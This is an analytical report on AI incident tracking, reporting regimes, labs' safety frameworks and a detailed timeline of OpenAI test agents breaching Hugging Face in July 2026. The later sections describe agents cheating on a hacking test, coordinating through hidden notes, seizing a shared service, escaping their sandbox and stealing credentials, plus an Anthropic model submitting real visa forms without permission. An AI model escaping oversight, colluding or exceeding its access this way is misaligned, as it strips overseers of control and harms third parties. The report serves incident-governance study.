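Researchers can also start from the full range of AI incidents, because volunteers and international organisations now keep public lists that include many forgotten ones. Researchers can use these lists to estimate how often harm from AI leads to a response, who responds and how.

### How the AI Incident Database works

The best-known list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started and modelled on aviation's accident records. It covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors check it and group reports of the same event into one incident. The entries include fatal Tesla crashes and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

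An incident therefore enters the database only if a journalist covers it, nearly always in English, and somebody submits the article. This favours surprising or controversial events. A few people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. One prolific contributor would stop looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. Unlike air accident investigators, who can examine the wreckage, these editors have only press coverage, which seldom explains the technical cause.

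California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which offers a rare chance to measure what the database misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the database's self-driving incidents, month by month, from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The database never gained more than four such incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The comparison is imperfect because some of the database's cases happened outside California or involved Teslas with a human supervising. The paper, which McGregor co-wrote, warns that a growing number of incidents may only mean that more people are using AI.

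### How often companies answer

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a public response from the company that built or ran the AI. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response.

Even that figure is too high, because Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents and found that only five of the 163 tagged reports were official company statements. The others quoted companies' answers to journalists, which often blamed a user or supplier, or described how victims, parents and lawmakers reacted. One official statement was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not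 explain what they would do differently.

Companies may have responded to many of the other incidents without anyone submitting evidence of it. The study is therefore better evidence that companies rarely publicly account for failures than that they rarely fix them.

Knowing who had built or run the AI did not make a tagged response more likely. The same company had built and run the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in 33% of those with a response. Nobody knew who had built or run the AI in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from other people demanding action.

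Outside pressure seems to matter more. Large technology companies had to engage when a regulator had authority over the harm, and otherwise tended to say little. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The victim's power may matter too. Microsoft only published a blog post after its chatbot Tay offended users, but it opened an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed an organisation. These comparisons involve very few cases, so they can only suggest explanations.

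### What people do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) counted responses much more broadly. The study took 9,705 entries from three collections, including the AI Incident Database, and used a language model to list every action described in one news article about each incident. The model found at least one action in 71% of all entries and in 95% of those from the AI Incident Database.

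This is consistent with the 5% above, because Popchanovska and colleagues counted actions by anybody, including lawsuits, police investigations and promises. Together, the two studies suggest that somebody nearly always reacts to an incident that reaches the news, but that the company responsible seldom gives a formal public account.

The language model then sorted the responses into 32 types. The table shows how common some of these types were among the 6,893 entries it classified. The ranges span the three collections, and one entry can count in several rows.

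| Response | Example | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | A judge fines lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | Microsoft examines how its researchers exposed internal data | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restrictions on the system or its use | OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payments and market measures | Air Canada compensates a passenger its chatbot misled | 12.6–15.8% |
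| Training and support | Character.AI hires safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | A company insists it obeyed the law and keeps its system running | 3.3–4.4% |

Technical fixes and changes to companies' internal governance together make up only about 15% of the labels the model assigned. The true share may be much larger, because newspapers seldom learn that engineers have retrained a model. Denial is probably also more common than it looks, since a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

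The sorting seems fairly reliable, because two people who labelled 300 of the entries agreed with the model more often than with each other. A bigger weakness is that the researchers used only one article per incident, usually the first listed, so they would miss a law passed two years later. They also counted promises as responses and did not check whether any of the responses worked.

### From a New Jersey school to new laws

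A case that Richards and colleagues followed in detail shows how a response can spread. In October 2023, Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that someone had used AI over the summer to make fake nude images of female students. A 14-year-old girl said more than 30 students were affected.

A parent wrote to other parents urging them to demand a better response, and a group of parents then met with the school. The school spoke to students about the consequences of misusing AI. Police opened an investigation but could not recover any images, which made it hard to identify who was responsible. The local council acknowledged the incident, and British newspapers reported it. The girl set up a charity and went with her mother to Washington to lobby for a law.

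New Jersey promised to make creating and sharing such images a crime, and a Republican and a Democrat in Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing them. New Jersey's governor signed a law in April 2025, and a federal law, different from the reintroduced bill, followed in May. Westfield alone does not explain these laws, because similar cases had occurred elsewhere, including in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. But lawmakers had sympathetic victims, an obvious gap in the law and a bill already written, which is close to what they need according to Kingdon's theory.

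The laws mainly target the people who make or share the images. Richards and colleagues point out that the debate largely ignored social media companies, which let people post deepfakes anonymously. The tools also can't be withdrawn, because thousands of people have copied the code. After adjusting for media attention and the spread of the tools, Abraham and colleagues estimate that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there through September 2025, when their data ended.

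Responses came faster when an authority could order one company to stop. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and to report its remedies within 20 days. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring, but maintained that it had obeyed the law.

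Frontier labs that keep control of their models are like Uber in this respect, so a government could stop them quickly if it had the authority and knew something had gone wrong.

### Why weak reporting blunts warnings

Governments often don't know what recorded AI incidents have changed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that organisations disagree even about what an AI incident is. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the standard definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm. Laws in the European Union and California use even narrower definitions.

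A definition of "incident" that requires harm leaves out many useful warnings. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Officials processed none of them, so there was little harm to report. But the model had acted on a real government system without permission, and it might have done the same somewhere more dangerous. Anthropic told the government about the incident voluntarily.

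Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) write in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that, as of April 2026, no binding rules on AI required anyone to report near misses. They argue that developers are usually the first to see a hazard but have the least reason to report it. If thieves copy a model, for example, the lab may detect the theft but never learn what they did with the copy, and someone harmed by the copy may not know where it came from.

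Other harms never produce a distinct event to report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Few of their conversations would count as incidents individually, and the total wouldn't count either if reporting rules assess each case separately.

No federal law requires AI developers in general to reveal dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), so American companies have wide discretion over what to disclose. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached a government health portal, then emailed a public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The public learned of the recent breaches only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved,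 according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

This matters for part (d) of the claim, that only an incident will change people's behaviour. An incident can only influence people who hear about it, and the company with the most to lose often decides who is told.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

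Partly because of that crash, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. International rules also call for investigations of serious near misses, to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

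The scheme works partly because NASA neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. A similar body for AI could take reports from lab employees, who may know about a close call that their managers would prefer to keep quiet. People often notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

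Anonymised near-miss reporting would be harder to run for AI than for aviation, for two reasons. An airline learns little of commercial value from a report that a rival's crew misread a chart, but a lab could learn from a near-miss report what a rival's new model can do. There are also so few frontier labs that readers might guess which one was involved even with the names removed.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

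Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that developers would always have to report, whether or not they caused harm. The list includes a model helping someone to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model, and developers losing control of one. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. For gradual harms such as psychological distress, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers track the usual rate and report any abnormal change.

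They tried their full set of rules on ten cases. One involved Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. Actual harm was low, but the rules still produced an alert. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was dismissed because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That shows a weakness in the approach, since the cause of a near miss may be unclear when an early report would be most useful.

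*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a model, a lab should write down its reasons for believing the model does not threaten national security. The lab would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of those claims. For example, if it had claimed that the model could not help an amateur attack the power grid, and then caught the model coaching someone to do so, it would have to report this even if no power was lost. Nuclear plants follow a similar principle. In 2024, one American plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

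Ortega accepts that labs would make fewer claims so that fewer events could contradict them, and suggests that a government agency could review the claims before release and insist on broad ones. The proposal also covers only publicly available models. It might therefore have missed the July breach, which happened during testing, unless labs had to make the same claims about models they use internally.

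Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. This could reveal patterns among events that seem trivial individually, but it could also overwhelm officials and make serious reports harder to find. A short list of events that must be reported would be easier to manage, though someone would have to decide in advance what belongs on it.

Any reporting system that relies on frontier labs will also miss models that people run on their own computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed tactics as it spread. They want independent reporting that covers such models and the agents built on them.

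Confidentiality encourages people to report incidents, but a secret report cannot alarm voters or show rival labs that a danger is real. Aviation keeps reports of close calls confidential, while public investigators examine serious accidents and publish their findings. AI has no equivalent investigators, so a confidential scheme alone might help engineers fix faults without informing the public.

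## What the labs promised and did before July 2026

AI has no public accident investigators, so frontier labs' own documents are the fullest record of what they knew before the Hugging Face breach. Each leading lab has a safety framework, a published statement of which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Because the labs wrote down what they feared and what they would do about it, these documents help test part (c) of the claim, that people judge the danger correctly but do not act.

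### How a safety framework works

The labs' basic method is to link a feared harm to a capability that testers can measure, then tie safeguards to that capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

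OpenAI set two thresholds in each area. A model is "High" in biology, for example, if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process itself by controlling laboratory equipment.

Before releasing a frontier model, staff run automated tests for signs that it may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They can also commission slower checks, such as laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a deputy makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

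A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many of the well-protected systems that society depends on. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. If a model met either condition, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

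OpenAI kept a lot of control over that promise. It would judge whether a model was Critical and which safeguards were good enough, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the Critical threshold for cybersecurity extremely high and the High threshold vague. After the breach, Platformer reported that some safety experts thought the models involved were Critical, and by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

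METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. The four without such conditions were those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

### How the promises changed

The three labs with the oldest frameworks have all revised them. The table compares what each first promised about stopping with the version in force at the start of July 2026.

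| Lab | First version | Version in force in July 2026 | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk stays critical despite safeguards | April 2025: halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if the required safeguards are not ready | February 2026, with later amendments: delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its close rivals are also careful | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
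| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put the model on hold or take other precautions | April 2026: no outside release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Google DeepMind may count the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept the risk |

**OpenAI** made some parts of its framework stricter in 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model counted as Critical for cyberattacks only if it could attack "all software projects", a standard that perhaps no model would ever meet. The new version lowered that threshold and explicitly covered powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff would use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised stronger requirements for showing that the company had sufficiently reduced a risk.

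OpenAI loosened the framework in other ways. It stopped tracking persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules could deal with it. In 2023 it had also promised that independent auditors would check its test results, but by 2025 it would bring in outside testers only if it thought a release warranted them and they were available.

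The 2023 version recommended a safety drill at least once a year, so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency despite "the pressures of our business or our culture". In 2025 OpenAI gave drills lower priority because it considered continuous attempts to break its safeguards a more durable approach. But testing whether a safeguard holds doesn't show whether anyone would notice if it failed and know whom to call, which is what a drill tests.

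Also new was a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly more careful than the least careful developer.

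**Anthropic** changed its promise the most and gave the fullest explanation. Its earlier changes were smaller. In October 2024 it extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to as much as six, because the old schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security level, ASL-3, need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* records that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger ASL-3 that same month. The argument may have been sound, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

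In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those results that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, Anthropic noted that the research institute RAND had judged its own highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

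Anthropic's main argument was that if one lab paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company changed its promise in anticipation of it.

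The new policy promises delays only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every close rival can make such an argument, it will match their precautions before going ahead. But if even one close rival is careless, neither promise applies. In that case, when a race is most dangerous, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

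People disagree about how much was lost. The first version let Anthropic relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", but since October 2024 it could relax them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* insisted that Anthropic had nevertheless presented the promise as unconditional. Williams and Freund agree that many people understood it that way and that Anthropic did not correct them. But both had already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require costly safeguards or a pause.

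In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report in some circumstances. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, a director of METR, liked the openness but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a lab with no clear line to stop at can justify each small step towards danger separately.

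**Google DeepMind** gradually softened its wording on putting models on hold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready, the lab would put it on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) says the response "may involve" a hold. The passage on response plans in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not mention one.

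Google DeepMind tightened its framework in other ways. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it called exploratory, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower thresholds that prompt action before a risk becomes severe. One covers models that are stealthy enough, and understand their situation well enough, that the lab cannot rule out their undermining human control. This threshold applies to risky uses inside the company as well as to public release.

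Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks, only before it releases a model outside the company, though it also expects security against theft. When it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, reasoning that its own release would then add little danger. It also argues that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI team member, describes the update as an improvement but notes that it does not explain who could block a release or when outside experts would take part.

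### What outsiders measured

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies' conduct in its AI Safety Index. Eight independent specialists assessed eight companies for the December 2025 edition, using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's.

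The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the institute has a stake in the result because it wants stricter limits on AI. Companies also earn marks for publishing documents, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The low marks for existential safety are harder to dismiss, because the labs with the best overall grades are also the ones that say they expect to build such systems soon.

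The time labs allow for testing is a more direct measure of their conduct. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, when they had once had months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true of standard tests, but it is less convincing for abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

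Labs have also published safety documents late or not at all. A model card or system card describes a model's tests and known risks, and labs usually publish it when they release the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card and published one the following month. When a card is late, people use the model before outsiders can check the tests, though the lab may still have run them.

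### Caution without a disaster

Labs have sometimes taken precautions before a disaster happened, which is evidence against the word "only" in part (d). Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Its evaluators had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons, so the company added filters to block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, so the precaution was real but did not require a great sacrifice.

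Project Glasswing cost Anthropic more. In April 2026 the company decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model for cybersecurity, to the general public. It gave access to selected organisations that run or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else while its competitors were free to catch up. It also gained publicity, and goodwill from some very large customers, so a rival could call the announcement marketing.

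Anthropic's written policy did not require this restriction. Cyberattacks had never been one of its formal thresholds, and Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite had removed even the references to them. Two months later the company withheld a model mainly because of its cyberattack capabilities. The policy would have been a poor guide to what Anthropic did here, because the company was more careful than it had promised.

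Other delays were shorter or ended when the competition changed. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. In July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, to run more safety tests, and released it the next month. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but kept it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started that race and waiting no longer seemed to slow anyone down. This is consistent with the models of competition between labs.

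All these cases concern public release. Withholding a model from customers does not contain it while the lab's own staff are testing it, and the Hugging Face breach began during testing.

### Ignorance, acceptance or pressure?

People at OpenAI had described the general hazard more than a year before July 2026, though the staff running a particular test may not have recognised it. In 2023 OpenAI worked through an example in which staff forecast that a model would reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stopped training it until safeguards were ready. In 2025 OpenAI warned that a model good enough at hacking might get past sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of a computer system, and could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

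The evidence that the labs knowingly accepted risk is stronger. OpenAI's framework makes its chief executive responsible for "accepting any residual risks". Anthropic promises to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and to admit when it considers a danger significant, even if other developers contribute more to that danger. A company could reasonably accept some risk, as hospitals and airlines do, but most of the people a severe AI accident would harm had no part in the decision.

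Competition explains some of this. All three labs wrote rivals' behaviour into their rules, and *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. Competition could also explain the shorter testing and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. It is a much weaker reason for giving up a yearly drill, which would hardly have delayed a product, or for not stating who can block a release, and both of these look more like neglect.

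Overall, the record best fits the view that the labs understood the danger in general, accepted more of it as competition grew, and sometimes neglected cheap precautions. But a lab that relaxes a rule has an incentive to blame its rivals, and readers cannot tell from its published explanation whether it would have kept the rule without them. Minutes of the executives' discussions might help settle this, especially if they show that the company rejected a cheaper option.

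The documents also cannot show whether OpenAI would have kept its promise to halt, because before the breach it had never publicly rated a model Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI later confirmed that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold, where the framework allowed development to continue.

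## The warning signs missed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. On 26 August, OpenAI published an account of the warning signs and how its staff had responded to them. Staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the breach.

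### The test and its missing safeguards

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and attack weaknesses in software. They ran as agents, separate copies that each had their own task. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Instead, they tried to cheat, which led to the break-in.

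In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally run these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the most that the models could do. That is a good reason to remove filters that make a model refuse to hack, but not to leave the model unmonitored while it hacks. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

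OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring after the breach, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so the version available in June might have done less well.

### Who knew what

The first signs came from training runs before the July test. In May, agents that should have been working separately began leaving one another notes on a shared internal service. At first they asked for files they needed for their tasks but could not reach. By 26 May some had also accessed the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access.

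OpenAI has not named the team or explained what its members thought was happening. They could easily have taken it for something harmless. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who later helped investigate the breach, guessed wrong when she read that agents were "leaving notes", even though she knew that a serious breach had followed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls assuming that this was a garbled reference to the summaries models write for their own use, or that agents occasionally came across one another's files.

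Whatever the team concluded, the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the notes. Pausing the training runs in May would have delayed research on several models, but telling the security leaders would have taken almost no effort. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June with the same shared service available. The model that later led the attack had trained while agents could use the service to exchange notes and reach the internet. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced it. Repairing the service early might therefore have changed what the model learned, as well as what it could reach.

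On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the notes and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not say why, but they may have been reassured because they expected hacking activity from a hacking test. They also seem to have missed that agents had taken control of the shared service the day before. OpenAI's account first mentions responders finding evidence of that in July.

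OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much stopping on 27 June would have disrupted its work. Stopping would have interrupted one test and delayed its results, which matters when those results help to set safeguards. But a run can be restarted, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no product launch depended directly on its score.

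The agents overloaded the shared service, and it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter controls and reported the flaw to the company that makes the service.

The responders repaired what they appear to have seen as a compromised piece of software. They did not recognise that a group of agents had learned to work together and would look for another way out. Two groups of OpenAI staff had by then found the notes, the team in May and the responders on 27 June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July still did not know about them or understand what they meant. The rebuild also happened to erase the notes. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight, in the time zone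 used in its report, agents were back on the internet. Waiting for somebody to work out what the agents had been doing would have meant more days without test results.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. It did so as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

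On 19 July another alarm pointed to odd behaviour inside OpenAI's own network. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first, but this time they began stopping the tests, about five and a half hours after the alarm. Investigating before stopping the tests gave agents time to read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, which is how the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It had not known about that role for most of the ten days referred to in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, whose title is based on a *Wall Street Journal* finding.

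OpenAI could stop a model when its staff recognised a problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that one day before the disclosure, OpenAI described pausing a different model that escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI admitted fault more clearly in its blog post of 26 August than in the accompanying technical report. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

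### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster is the best-known account of how competent people carry on despite repeated warnings. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

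In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that managers had broadly followed NASA's rules and that the underlying problem had built up over years. Many people had concluded that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan had at first suspected something similar.

Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found that it had after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that a ring could survive worse, and formally accepted the risk. When damage appeared on later flights, they judged it against what they had already accepted, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The deviation was in how the joint performed, although people often use the phrase for staff who habitually break safety rules. The engineers didn't feel that they were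 cutting corners because they had followed a proper procedure for deciding that the deviation was acceptable.

Vaughan thought two other features of NASA kept the process going. One was what she called a "culture of production", in which staff saw meeting deadlines and budgets as part of doing the job well, so nobody had to order them to take risks. The other was "structural secrecy", in which the division of work kept information from people who needed it, even though nobody was trying to hide it. She also noticed that warnings tended to be ambiguous, mixed with good news, or so frequent that people took them less seriously.

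### How well Vaughan's account fits

The decision of 27 June looks like one step in the process Vaughan described. Staff noticed something that should not have happened, found an explanation, and let the work continue. Nothing terrible happened for the next two weeks, and in experiments near misses come to seem reassuring in the same way. But normalisation needs a series of such decisions, each relying on the last. At NASA it took more than four years and 24 flights, and many of the same engineers worked on the joint throughout. OpenAI's warnings all came within about six weeks, and the people who received them may not have known of one another's findings.

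The response on 5 July fits less well, because staff treated the agents' control of the shared service as a security incident and tried to end it rather than accepting it. But NASA and Thiokol were also working on a better joint while the shuttle kept flying. In both cases, those responsible started a repair and resumed work before they understood the problem.

The missing precedent may be ordinary reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. OpenAI describes this as a common problem that it works constantly to fix, and staff who see models cheat every week may think little of one more case. The newsletter essay *What happened* reports a more serious allegation from an anonymous OpenAI insider, who said that related incidents had been happening "for a while", including agents leaving notes for future versions of themselves about getting round the company's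 controls. If managers had reviewed those incidents and judged them tolerable, Vaughan's account would fit much better. For now, the only evidence for the allegation is one unnamed person's word, reported second-hand.

Structural secrecy fits better than normalisation. Before *Challenger*, the evidence about cold was scattered over many flights. The commission that investigated the accident found that all four earlier launches below 65°F (18°C) had seal damage, but only three of the twenty warmer ones did. Nobody had presented this full comparison in the argument the night before the launch. OpenAI's leaders likewise lacked the observations from May and June when they let testing resume in July. Thiokol's engineers did object beforehand, however, whereas no published account shows anyone at OpenAI arguing for stopping the tests on 27 June or keeping them stopped on 7 July.

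### Three other explanations

OpenAI's own account most directly supports poor communication between teams as the explanation. This explains what happened in July well, because leaders would have had a reason to look beyond the damaged software if they had known about the notes. It does not explain why the advice on 27 June was to let the test run, since the responders that day already knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network. That advice was an error of judgement, or perhaps nobody had told the staff on call what would justify stopping a test.

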